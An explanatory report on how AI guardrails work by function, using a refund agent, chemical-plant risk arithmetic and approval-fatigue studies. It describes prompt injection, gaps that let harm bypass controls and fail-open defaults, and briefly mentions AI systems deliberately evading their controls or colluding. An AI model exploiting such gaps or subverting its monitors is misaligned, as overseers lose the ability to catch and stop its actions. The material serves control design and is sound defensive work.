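# Types of AI guardrails by function: advisory, detective, preventive, containment and recovery controls

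## What the five kinds of control do

An AI guardrail, or control, is any measure placed around an AI system to make harm less likely, smaller or shorter. Examples include an instruction telling a chatbot not to give medical advice, a filter that withholds a violent image, a spending limit on a shopping assistant, and a backup of the files that a coding assistant edits. Developers rely on guardrails partly because changing the model itself is slow and uncertain. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski note in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a team can update a guardrail without retraining the model, and can apply one set of filters to many uses.

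An advisory control gives a warning or instruction that a person or a model is free to ignore. A preventive control stops an output or action before it takes effect. A detective control identifies and reports an event but does not itself stop it. A containment control limits how far harm can spread once something has gone wrong, and a recovery control restores an earlier state, repairs damage or compensates the people who suffered it. The distinction matters because each kind leaves a different gap. For example, a system with detective controls but no preventive ones may report a harmful output but will not block it.

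Some writers use "guardrail" more narrowly. Burt and colleagues mean filters that prevent certain kinds of output, such as keyword lists and toxicity detectors, and their claim that guardrails are not enough depends on that meaning. The monitoring they recommend in addition is itself a guardrail in the broad sense. *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, reserves the phrase "real guardrail" for deterministic enforcement, which excludes anything written in a prompt. Microsoft comes closer to the broad sense, defining a guardrail as a named collection of controls, some of which may only attach a label to what they find. This report uses "guardrail" in the broad sense, as a synonym for "control".

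### A refund agent with one control of each kind

An online shop might use a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as code, databases or payments. This one reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and calls a payment tool that sends money back to a card. The risk is that it issues a refund the shop does not owe. This could happen if a customer lies, the model misreads the policy, or someone plants text in a message that the model treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

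| When it acts | Function | In the refund agent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Advisory | A refund policy in the agent's prompt, and a warning on screen when staff handle an odd-looking case | A model that does not follow the policy, or a person who clicks on |
| Between the decision and its effect | Preventive | A check that compares each refund with the order record before any money moves | A wrongful refund that matches the record |
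| During or after the event | Detective | A monitor that reads the refund log and alerts staff to strange patterns | An alert that nobody acts on |
| While harm is spreading | Containment | A cap on the total that the agent can refund in an hour | Losses below the cap |
| After the harm | Recovery | A procedure for reversing refunds | Money that has already left the receiving account |

A wrongful refund shows how the controls in the table work. A customer asks for $40 back on a lamp and never returns it. The policy in the prompt requires a return, but the customer's story is persuasive and the model approves the refund. The payment check finds a $40 order under the customer's name and allows the refund, because it has no access to the warehouse records that would show whether the lamp came back. That night the log monitor flags a card that has received nine refunds in a week and alerts a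 member of staff. Until someone responds, only the hourly cap limits further losses. Staff then reverse as many of the nine refunds as the payment provider still allows. The response time, from the start of a harmful event until something or someone stops it, runs here from the first bad refund until staff block the card. The monitor shortens it only by getting staff to act sooner.

The refund cap is the least obvious entry. Once refunds reach the limit, the system refuses the next one, so the cap does prevent that single refund. But it doesn't distinguish between honest and wrongful refunds. Its designers assume that some wrongful ones have already gone through, and they limit the total. The function of a control therefore depends partly on which harm one has in mind, and calling a control "preventive" is incomplete without saying what it prevents. Sandboxing, which Anthropic offers for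 its coding agent, is another example. The operating system restricts which files and network connections the agent can reach, which prevents damage outside the boundary but does nothing about mistakes inside it.

### What follows detection

Most controls contain a detector, the part that judges whether something is wrong. People often name a control after its detector ("we have a fraud classifier"), but the control's function depends on what the system does with the detector's verdict.

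Suppose the shop trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to score every refund request for signs of fraud. If a high score puts a warning on a staff member's screen, the classifier is part of an advisory control. If the score goes into a log that someone reads in the morning, the control is detective. If the payment tool refuses every request above some score, the control is preventive, and the payment tool is the enforcement point, the place in the system where software can check an action and refuse it. If three high scores in an hour switch the agent off, the classifier is part of a containment control. The classifier makes the same mistakes on the same requests in all four arrangements, but the consequences of those mistakes are very different.

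Commercial products offer this choice as a setting. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, each control specifies a risk, one or more points at which to scan for it, and a response. Microsoft offers "annotate" and "annotate and block" as responses for models, but only "annotate and block" for agents. The results returned to the application have one field for whether the classifier detected something and another for whether the system filtered it. In a sample result published by Microsoft, the system detects that some generated code matches a public repository and lets the code through with a citation attached. The control has no further effect unless the application's developer displays the citation.

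A guardrail's setting can also change over a product's life. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway between applications and models, advises customers to start in "Audit" mode, which logs violations but lets them pass, and to turn on blocking once the results look right. This is sensible because it lets a team count false alarms before any of them affects a customer. Turning on blocking changes the guardrail from a detective control to a preventive one, even though its name stays the same.

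One detector can support both prevention and containment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each action the coding agent proposes and prevents those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions by hand. Anthropic presents this fallback as a remedy for an agent that cannot make progress, but it also works as containment, because repeated blocks are some evidence that the session has gone wrong, and the fallback gives the agent less freedom from then on. The fallback needs a user present to approve actions. In non-interactive runs, according to Anthropic, repeated blocks do not stop the run.

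A control's function depends as much on when it acts as on how it responds. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, an application that waits for a model's whole answer normally receives nothing if the answer is filtered. If the application streams the answer, the user receives text segment by segment until the filter detects something and the stream ends. LangWatch, another vendor of guardrail software, says that with its own product, recipients keep any pieces already sent. A filter on a stream therefore prevents the rest of a harmful answer but only contains the part already sent. If a shop streams text to customers and sends payments in one piece, the same classifier could serve a different function for each.

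A response cannot help when the detector never checks the action. Coverage is the share of possible actions that pass through a given control, and a bypass is any way, deliberate or accidental, that harm can occur without the control acting on it. If a refund agent can also issue store credit through a second tool, and the payment check applies only to the first, store credit bypasses the check without any attack. Ordinary configuration can create such gaps. In Foundry, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its underlying model. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose own guardrail scans for violent content in the user's message and the final reply but has no control on tool calls. The system then doesn't scan anything the agent sends to its tools, which for a refund agent includes the calls that issue refunds.

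### Advice to people and advice to models

Before language models, advisory controls were warnings that a person read and decided how to act on. Now they also include instructions that a model reads in its prompt. The refund agent has both kinds. The two kinds fail for different reasons, but nothing in the system makes either the person or the model comply.

Claude Code illustrates how advisory controls work on a model. Its users write standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Anthropic describes these files as context rather than enforced configuration, and warns that the wording affects how reliably the model follows them. It also calls them advisory, and reports that an overlong file leads the model to ignore part of it. According to Anthropic, the model follows a "never do this" rule most of the time, but can fail to do so in a long session, in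 an ambiguous situation, or after a prompt injection in a file it has opened. When a session grows long, the software also condenses the conversation, and instructions that belong to a subfolder drop out of the model's context until the agent next reads a file there.

For anything that must not happen, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the surrounding software runs at a fixed moment, such as just before the agent uses a tool. A hook can inspect the proposed action and refuse it. The refund shop could turn the rule "never refund more than the customer paid" from advice into prevention by moving it from the prompt into four lines of code in front of the payment tool. Hooks are "deterministic" in that the check always runs, but some leave the decision to a language model, so the verdict is still a matter of judgement, as Anthropic acknowledges. One kind of hook keeps the agent from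 finishing until its work passes a test, but Anthropic says it lets the agent finish after eight consecutive blocks, presumably to keep it from looping forever.

Prompt instructions are still useful for decisions that nobody can write down as a rule. Code can compare two numbers, but it cannot easily express "be generous with a customer whose parcel arrived broken, and careful with one who changes the story". A model that follows such instructions most of the time will also send fewer bad requests to the payment check.

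A warning that the user can click past is a soft stop, and a block that the user cannot override is a hard stop. A request for approval falls between them. It is preventive in form, because nothing happens until a person agrees, but it relies on that person to catch problems. Anthropic observes of its own approval prompts that after the tenth "you're not really reviewing anymore, you're just clicking through". If a staff member approves every refund without checking, the request is effectively just a notice. How often this happens has to be measured, because the design of the screen doesn't show it.

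### Where the terms come from

Long before AI, auditors divided an organisation's internal controls into preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud from happening, and detective controls, which find it afterwards. They have tended to favour preventive controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the internal control rules for federal agencies, and its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) tells managers to give priority to preventive controls. An earlier draft, *Federal Internal Control Standards*, applies the idea to programmes that an agency must launch quickly, such as emergency aid. It tells managers to look for preventive controls that can work before the benefits go out, even when time is short, and to run detective controls more often where prevention is not feasible.

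Information security sorts controls into three types. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022 tags each of its 93 controls by type. Schellman, a firm that assesses companies against such standards, explains that preventive controls act before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs, and corrective controls afterward.

"Corrective" covers both shutting off a runaway agent and repairing what it did. These jobs call for different tools and often different people, and they need separate names when software can act thousands of times an hour. The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them into "respond", which includes containing an incident, and "recover", which restores normal operation. The UK government's guide to risk management, *The Orange Book*, also uses the term "containment" and groups it with the incident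 and continuity arrangements that an organisation should have ready in case a risk occurs.

Chemical plant engineers think about safety in a similar way. They use the term "barrier" for both an automatic trip that shuts a valve before a tank overflows and a wall around the tank that holds the spill if the trip fails. They expect an active barrier to detect a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. A gas sensor with nothing connected to it therefore does not qualify, and the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

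The advisory control most closely resembles the "directive" control, a category that some risk managers add to preventive, detective and corrective controls. University of Exeter's *Risk and control types* lists policy, process and training as directive controls, which set rules that people must follow, and says they need follow-up from other kinds of control. It describes preventive controls as a "hard stop", the most effective kind and the most difficult to implement. "Advisory" is the better word for AI systems because it makes clear that the control does nothing when the reader does not comply. The older labels can hide this. VMIA, the state of Victoria's public insurer, gives an example in which fire-safety training is preventive, smoke alarms are detective and insurance is corrective. Exeter would call the training directive. VMIA's label fairly describes the training's purpose, since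 training does make fires less likely, but the training is advisory by the definitions used here because a trained employee can still prop open a fire door.

Classifying controls by type is useful mainly for exposing an imbalance. O'Reilly's *Mastering Risk Management* points out that a firm with detective and corrective controls, but no directive or preventive ones, is unlikely to stop an event from occurring, though it may be well placed to reduce the impact. That approach is reasonable for a flood, since a firm can't stop the rain, but harder to defend for a refund agent, because the shop controls the software that every payment passes through.

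### Wrong verdicts and broken controls

A control that is running can still make two kinds of error. In an invented example, the refund agent attempts 1,000 refunds, of which 10 are wrongful, and the payment check stops 8 of those 10. Its miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a detector lets through, is 20%. If it also stops 99 of the 990 honest refunds, its false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it marks as harmful, is 10%. The two rates have different denominators, so a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show either one.

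Operators can usually trade missed cases for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving a threshold. Microsoft's content filters, for instance, grade text by severity, and Microsoft lets most customers choose whether to flag everything from low severity upwards or only the most severe material. The wider setting misses less but raises more false alarms. The right threshold depends on the control's function. A false alarm from the log monitor takes a few minutes of someone's attention, one from the payment check leaves an honest customer without a refund, and one from a detector that triggers a shutdown stops service for everybody. A shutdown may therefore need a much stricter threshold than a warning.

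The control can also break. It fails open if actions still go ahead without it, and fails closed if they stop. Suppose the server that runs the payment check crashes on a Saturday and isn't fixed until Monday. If the check fails open, the agent pays every refund in the meantime, including those the check would have stopped. If it fails closed, the agent pays no refunds until the server is fixed.

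Vendors disagree about what should happen by default when a guardrail fails. If Microsoft's content filter is down or too slow, Microsoft returns the model's answer unfiltered with the usual success code, and developers will know only if they look for an error message inside the results. LangWatch refuses the request unless the customer chooses otherwise, on the principle that a check that could not finish "is not a pass". TrueFoundry sells two versions of its blocking mode, which differ only in whether they allow or refuse the request when the guardrail itself has an error.

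Cisco's *Fail modes*, the documentation for an agent guardrail named DefenseClaw, gives the fullest account of the trade-off. It covers two failures, an unreachable checking service and an unusable reply from that service. In both cases the guardrail fails open by default, with a warning. When the service is unreachable, Cisco reasons that disabling a developer's tools over a brief restart is worse than a short gap in inspection. An unusable reply probably means that someone has misconfigured the system, and failing closed makes that impossible to ignore, but Cisco still recommends failing open for ordinary use. For strict production systems, it recommends failing closed on unusable replies. For regulated systems with many customers, it recommends failing closed in both cases and adding an alarm that calls someone as soon as the service goes down. The same page warns that an older setting,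 still in the configuration file and set to "closed" by default, has no effect on how these checks fail. Someone who read only that line would wrongly conclude that the system fails closed by default.

Only controls that actions have to wait for, such as the payment check and the hourly cap, offer this choice. If the cap's running total is unavailable, the shop must either pay refunds without a limit or stop paying them. Refunds never wait for the log monitor, so they continue when it crashes. Staff who receive no alerts can't tell whether the monitor has failed or has found nothing to report unless they send a known bad case through and check for an alert.

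## What calculation shows about combining controls

Designers of AI systems usually stack several controls so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, a strategy engineers call defence in depth. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), the AI industry has converged on this approach, combining input filters, output monitors, checks on agents and continuous adversarial testing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for enforcing legal limits on AI systems, relies on the same reasoning, that every layer has weaknesses but an accident occurs only when weaknesses in every layer align. How much protection a stack gives depends on how often each layer fails and on whether the layers tend to fail together, and chemical engineers have a method for calculating it.

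### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a rough calculation of how often a particular accident will happen despite the protections against it. Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) set out common rules based on their practice. Before LOPA, according to the book, "the loudness or persistence of an individual" sometimes decided how many protections a plant needed.

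An analyst picks one accident, estimates how often the event that could start it occurs, and multiplies by the probability that each layer fails when needed. BowTie Pro, which sells risk-analysis software, takes the formula from the Center's guidelines. In words, it is:

frequency of harm = frequency of the starting event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability that the first layer fails, p₂ is the probability that the second fails, and so on. Multiplying them is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer failing doesn't change how likely another is to fail.

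Chambers (2020) works through an example for the UK's Health and Safety Executive in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. Ships fill a petrol tank about 50 times a year, and staff connect the wrong tank once in 200 fills, or once every four years. Three layers guard against an overfill: a high-level alarm, a check by an operator in the field, and an automatic trip. Each fails one time in ten, so all three fail together one time in 1,000, and connecting the wrong tank causes an overfill about once in 4,000 years.

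Chambers sets the alarm's probability of failure to 1 when the accident begins with the tank's level gauge sticking, because the alarm takes its reading from that gauge and so fails too. He also adds up the frequencies of all five ways in which the tank could overfill, and finds that the site needs to cut its risk by a further factor of about 220, compared with 60 if only the worst of them is considered.

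The same calculation works for the refund agent. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 are wrongful refunds. A blocker with a 20% miss rate leaves 4 of them. A monitor that catches 75% of those leaves 1:

20 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1

These rates are invented, and only tests on real blockers and monitors could supply true ones. The answer counts only the wrongful refunds that neither control catches, but the three that only the monitor catches have also gone out. LOPA treats those three the same as refunds that the blocker stopped. Chambers points out that a layer that makes an accident rarer and a layer that makes it less severe look the same in the arithmetic.

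A layer's probability of failure should include every way of getting past it. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) report what several companies found about the relief valves that protect vessels from excess pressure. The relief valves failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But 1% to 4% of the time, workers had cut off the relief valve by leaving another valve on the same pipe shut, despite a tag meant to keep it open. For the refund agent, the equivalent is a gap in coverage. If 10% of wrongful refunds go out as store credit, which the blocker never checks, it stops 80% of the other 90%, or 72% of the total. As a result, 5.6 wrongful refunds a day get past it instead of 4.

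### Common-cause failure

The monitor catches 75% of wrongful refunds in general, and the calculation assumes that it also catches 75% of the four that the blocker missed. But those four are not a random sample. They are the ones that looked honest to the blocker, and if the monitor runs on the same model, they will probably look honest to the monitor as well. Suppose it catches only 20% of them:

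20 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 3.2

The shop now misses 3.2 wrongful refunds a day instead of 1, and the monitor adds very little to the blocker. Testing each control separately would not reveal the problem. Tested alone, the monitor could still catch 75% of all wrongful refunds, because it could catch 89% of those the blocker stops anyway.

This is a common-cause failure, in which two or more controls fail together for the same reason. In the risk assessment lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause of a failure from the "coupling factor" that exposes several components to it. Typical coupling factors are a shared design, software, maintenance staff or location. The shared model is one coupling factor in the refund agent, but there may be others. If neither control has access to the warehouse records, both will miss the customer who keeps the lamp, whichever models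 they use.

According to the IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, most then-recent risk studies had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the frequency of reactor core damage. One defence is diversity, which means using components that differ enough not to share a weakness. Analysts usually treat fully diverse components as safe from common-cause failure, but the guide warns about diverse components that contain identical parts. A shop that buys its blocker and its monitor from different vendors could have this problem without knowing it if both vendors built on the same model.

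The beta-factor model is the most widely used way to put a number on common-cause failure. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause disables every component at once and that all other failures are independent. Applied to the four refunds that the blocker misses, this means that the monitor catches none of the share β and 75% of the rest:

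wrongful refunds left = 4 × [β + (1 − β) × 0.25] = 1 + 3β

The monitor leaves 1 wrongful refund if beta is 0, as in the original calculation, and all 4 if beta is 1. The 3.2 in the example corresponds to a beta of about 0.73. Rausand reports that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives betas between 0.01 and 0.1 for the sensors in industrial safety systems. A beta of 0.1 would leave only 1.3 wrongful refunds. But the checklist's questions cover physical separation and differences in technology, and two detectors that share a model would do badly on them.

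Shared causes matter more as the individual controls improve. Suppose two sensors each fail one time in 100. If they are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. With a beta of 10%, both fail about one time in 900, and if a third identical sensor is added, all three still fail about one time in 1,000. The model probably understates the value of the third sensor because it cannot represent a cause that disables only two of the three, a limitation Rausand lists.

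Dependence can also help. Rausand notes that the failure of one component sometimes makes the failure of another less likely. A shop could aim for this by training its monitor on refunds the blocker has missed. The monitor might then catch more than 75% of the four, even if it did worse than the blocker on ordinary cases.

Bridges and colleagues write that analysts cannot use LOPA if the layers are not independent. They need a more detailed method, such as a fault tree, which traces an accident back through every combination of failures that could cause it. Bridges and colleagues also forbid counting the same work group twice in one scenario. If the shop's night shift both approves odd-looking refunds and answers the monitor's alerts, it counts as one layer. They have seen organisations break the independence rule by modelling one safety system as two, which lowers the calculated probability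 of failure because it ignores the parts that the two halves share.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) includes a section on the "arithmetic of independence" and where it fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that extra layers help only when they address relevant failures and avoid unnecessary shared vulnerabilities. By that test, a second copy of the same classifier adds almost nothing, because it has the same vulnerabilities as the first.

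### False alarms when harm is rare

LOPA counts harm that gets through but leaves out the harmless actions that a control stops by mistake. When harm is rare, those mistakes can easily outnumber the correct stops. Of the refund agent's 10,000 daily actions, 9,980 are harmless. If the blocker has a false alarm rate of 1%, it stops about 100 of them, along with 16 of the 20 wrongful refunds. Only 16 of its about 116 stops, or roughly one in seven, are correct.

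This is the base-rate problem. The share of stops that are correct depends on how common the harm is as well as on how good the detector is. The table shows results for one blocker, with a 20% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, at different rates of fraud.

| Wrongful actions in 10,000 | Wrongful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 100 | 2% |
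| 20 | 16 | 100 | 14% |
| 200 | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

The last row resembles a test in which half of the examples are harmful. A blocker that is right 99% of the time when it blocks something in such a test can be wrong six times out of seven in use, because harmful examples are rarer there.

Each layer also makes the next one's job harder, because the errors that remain are rarer. Only four wrongful refunds remain among the roughly 9,900 actions that the blocker allows. The monitor catches 75% of them, which gives three correct alerts a day. If it also has a 1% false alarm rate, it raises about 99 false alerts a day, so only about one alert in 34 is correct. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may well start skipping alerts, and so miss wrongful refunds that the monitor flagged.

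Adding a blocker has a similar drawback. It reduces misses, because the miss rates of independent blockers multiply, but the false alarms roughly add up. If the shop placed a second, independent blocker with the same error rates after the first, the number of wrongful refunds that got through would fall from 4 to 0.8, but the number of harmless actions stopped would rise from about 100 to about 199.

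Being right one time in seven can still be worthwhile. At $100 a refund, the 16 correct stops save the shop $1,600 a day. If staff can review and release a stopped action in two minutes, clearing the 100 mistaken stops takes a little over three hours, which costs far less than the fraud.

### Time and the value of detection

A monitor's catch rate doesn't show how soon anyone acts on what it catches. Take a smaller shop, whose agent normally pays only a few refunds an hour. At the start of an hour, a fraudster finds a way to obtain wrongful refunds of $100 and begins collecting one a minute. The monitor alerts staff after 15 minutes, and they take another two hours to stop the agent. The response time is two and a quarter hours:

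60 refunds an hour × $100 × 2.25 hours = $13,500

Slow detection accounts for only $1,500 of this loss. Even a monitor that raised the alert on the first refund would leave $12,000 of it, whereas halving the time staff take to respond to the alert would save $6,000.

Now suppose the shop caps refunds at $1,000 per clock hour. The agent reaches the cap ten minutes into each hour. It does this three times before staff stop it, so the loss is at most $3,000. In the first hour, the cap takes effect five minutes before the alert, when nobody yet knows anything is wrong. The cap also blocks legitimate refunds for the remaining 50 minutes of the hour.

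Recovery reduces the remaining loss. If the shop gets back 60% of the money, it ends up losing $5,400 without the cap or $1,200 with it. The table compares these results with two possible improvements.

| Response | Loss without cap | Loss with cap | Without cap, 60% recovered | With cap, 60% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert after 15 minutes, stop two hours later | $13,500 | $3,000 | $5,400 | $1,200 |
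| Immediate alert, stop two hours later | $12,000 | $2,000 | $4,800 | $800 |
| Alert after 15 minutes, stop one hour later | $7,500 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $800 |

The cap applies to each clock hour, so if the fraud begins at ten minutes to the hour, the same response time spans four clock hours instead of three, and the loss rises to $3,500. A cap on any 60-minute period would hold the loss to $3,000 whenever the fraud began. The recovery rate is also less fixed than it appears in the table. A fraudster with two hours can move money out of reach, so a faster response would probably raise the share that the shop recovers as well as reducing the initial loss.

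Process engineers apply a similar test to people. In the petrol tank example, Chambers counts the field operator's check as a layer only if the operator can stop the filling in time to prevent an overfill. Filling the tank takes about 24 hours, so the operator often has time, but an AI agent can do its damage before anyone opens the alert.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires detection and intervention to be faster than the AI system for any action relevant to safety. Where they are not, the system should be slowed down, or its outputs held back, until oversight can keep up. The refund agent could hold every payment for three hours. Staff would then have time to cancel all 135 wrongful refunds before any money moved, which would make the monitor and the staff part of a preventive control. Honest customers would also wait three hours, but most would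 hardly notice. A one-hour hold would still leave a loss of $7,500.

### Objections to the method

The refund calculations treat misses as random, but fraudsters do not behave randomly. If a blocker misses 20% of wrongful requests, someone who tries ten different stories has an 89% chance of getting at least one past it, assuming that the attempts are independent. The fraudster can then repeat the story that worked, and the blocker's miss rate against that story may be close to 100%. An AI system that tries to evade its own controls would pose the same problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research on intentional subversion by AI models and on secret collusion between agents. LOPA's inventors had no reason to allow for this, because a petrol tank does not try to evade its controls. The problem affects the hourly cap less, because the cap does not depend on recognising fraud. A better story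 does not increase the $3,000, though a payment route that the cap doesn't cover would.

The probabilities are also uncertain. Bridges and colleagues complain that even in the chemical industry, analysts pick failure rates from published lists without checking that their own equipment achieves them, and that a site with 20 years of records may still have too few failures to justify a better figure. Common-cause failures are even rarer, and the IAEA guide considered it highly unlikely that a single nuclear plant would have enough data on them. It recommended using the records of many plants.

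AI developers are in a worse position, because an update to a model can make last month's error rates obsolete. The most important number in the refund example, the share of the blocker's misses that the monitor catches, is the hardest to measure because the shop doesn't know about the refunds that both controls missed. It can test the system with known bad cases, but it needs many of them. If it plants 100 wrongful refunds and the controls catch every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The planted cases also have to resemble what real fraudsters do.

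Analysts can also misjudge the harm itself. In 2005 an overfilled petrol tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, caused a series of explosions and a fire that burned for five days. Bridges and colleagues think few analysts would have predicted this, and that most would have expected the spilled petrol to collect inside the wall around the tank and burn there. On that assumption, LOPA would have made the protections that engineers now consider necessary look excessive.

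Money is a poor measure when harm is irreversible. The shop can recover 60% of a sum of money, but nobody can restore a patient's privacy in the same way after an agent publishes their medical records. If such harm has a price, enough small savings can also outweigh it. LOPA can use a frequency limit instead. Because an explosion at the tank could hurt members of the public, Chambers sets a maximum frequency of one in ten million per year and checks whether the layers achieve it. An AI developer could set a similar limit for actions that cannot be undone, but showing that a system met it would be much harder, for the reasons already given.

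The method's defenders accept much of this criticism. Bridges and colleagues say LOPA gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and that some analysts "cook" the result by adding factors until it meets the target. They recommend LOPA for the small share of scenarios that are too confusing for a team to judge by experience. If the refund figures are equally uncertain, the difference between 1 and 3.2 missed refunds a day is not much larger than the error in the estimate.

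But even a rough calculation is useful, because it shows which assumption the conclusion depends on. The claim that two controls leave one wrongful refund a day assumes that the monitor catches 75% of what the blocker misses. If nobody has measured that rate, the claim depends on the two controls being independent, and a better score for either one alone would not show that they are. In the smaller shop, the assumption to question is the two hours between the alert and the stop. The arithmetic shows that, without a cap, a faster monitor would save at most $1,500 of the $13,500, so a manager who planned to buy one might instead give the night shift a switch that turns the agent off.

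## Experiments with warnings and requests for approval

The refund calculations used invented failure rates, but researchers have measured real ones for warnings and requests for approval. Most are worse than the 20% miss rate assumed for the shop's blocker.

A warning prevents harm only if it appears before the decision and the person notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Small losses at each step compound. If people notice 80% of warnings, understand 80% of those, believe 80% of what they understand and act on 80% of what they believe, only 41% of the warnings have any effect.

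An action that needs approval can't proceed until someone gives it, so a person who wants the work finished has to press "approve" many times a day. Approving is nearly always the right decision, and pressing the button can become a habit.

### Noticing and understanding

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes flawed in ways that the automatic checks missed. Participants usually spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others came across evidence of the defect but misread it. This resembles a common-cause failure, because a reviewer who looks closely only when a test fails adds little protection against defects that the tests miss.

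A person can also read a request carefully without understanding what approving it will do. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has put raw invoice rows in the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests with 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

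| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

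Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last change only reorganised the facts, and its benefit is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the ordinary prompt. People might give a request 33 seconds in a 20-minute study and far less when they face dozens a day. The researchers also supplied correct statements of the consequences. The software that would have to produce these statements detected 89% of violations in testing, so reviewers would get no help with the rest.

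When coding agents ask for approval, they often show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. In one case, an agent asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained.

### Approval fatigue

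People who are asked to approve many actions can stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for replacing most of the coding agent's approval requests with a classifier that checks its actions.

In 2026 Anthropic compared human approval with a classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

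Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a careless click could not damage anything they cared about. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but it can't be the main problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands or didn't expect any to be dangerous.

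Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they look closely when they have their own view of the answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may equally reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep work moving.

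Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference could partly reflect different users or different work.

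People who tire of approval requests pay less attention to them and also turn them off, so fewer actions are reviewed. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, which probably helped. Bad requests were also common, which gave participants a reason to keep reading. They may have made fewer mistakes than the figure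 suggests, since some approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Asking less often, which should reduce fatigue, didn't make participants more careful, though even the full 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. In a second group, a model approved 8 harmless actions by itself and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overreached. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that reached them, compared with 40% in the first group. Overall, the third group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.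 Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't confirm this, partly because each person's rules determined which requests they saw.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

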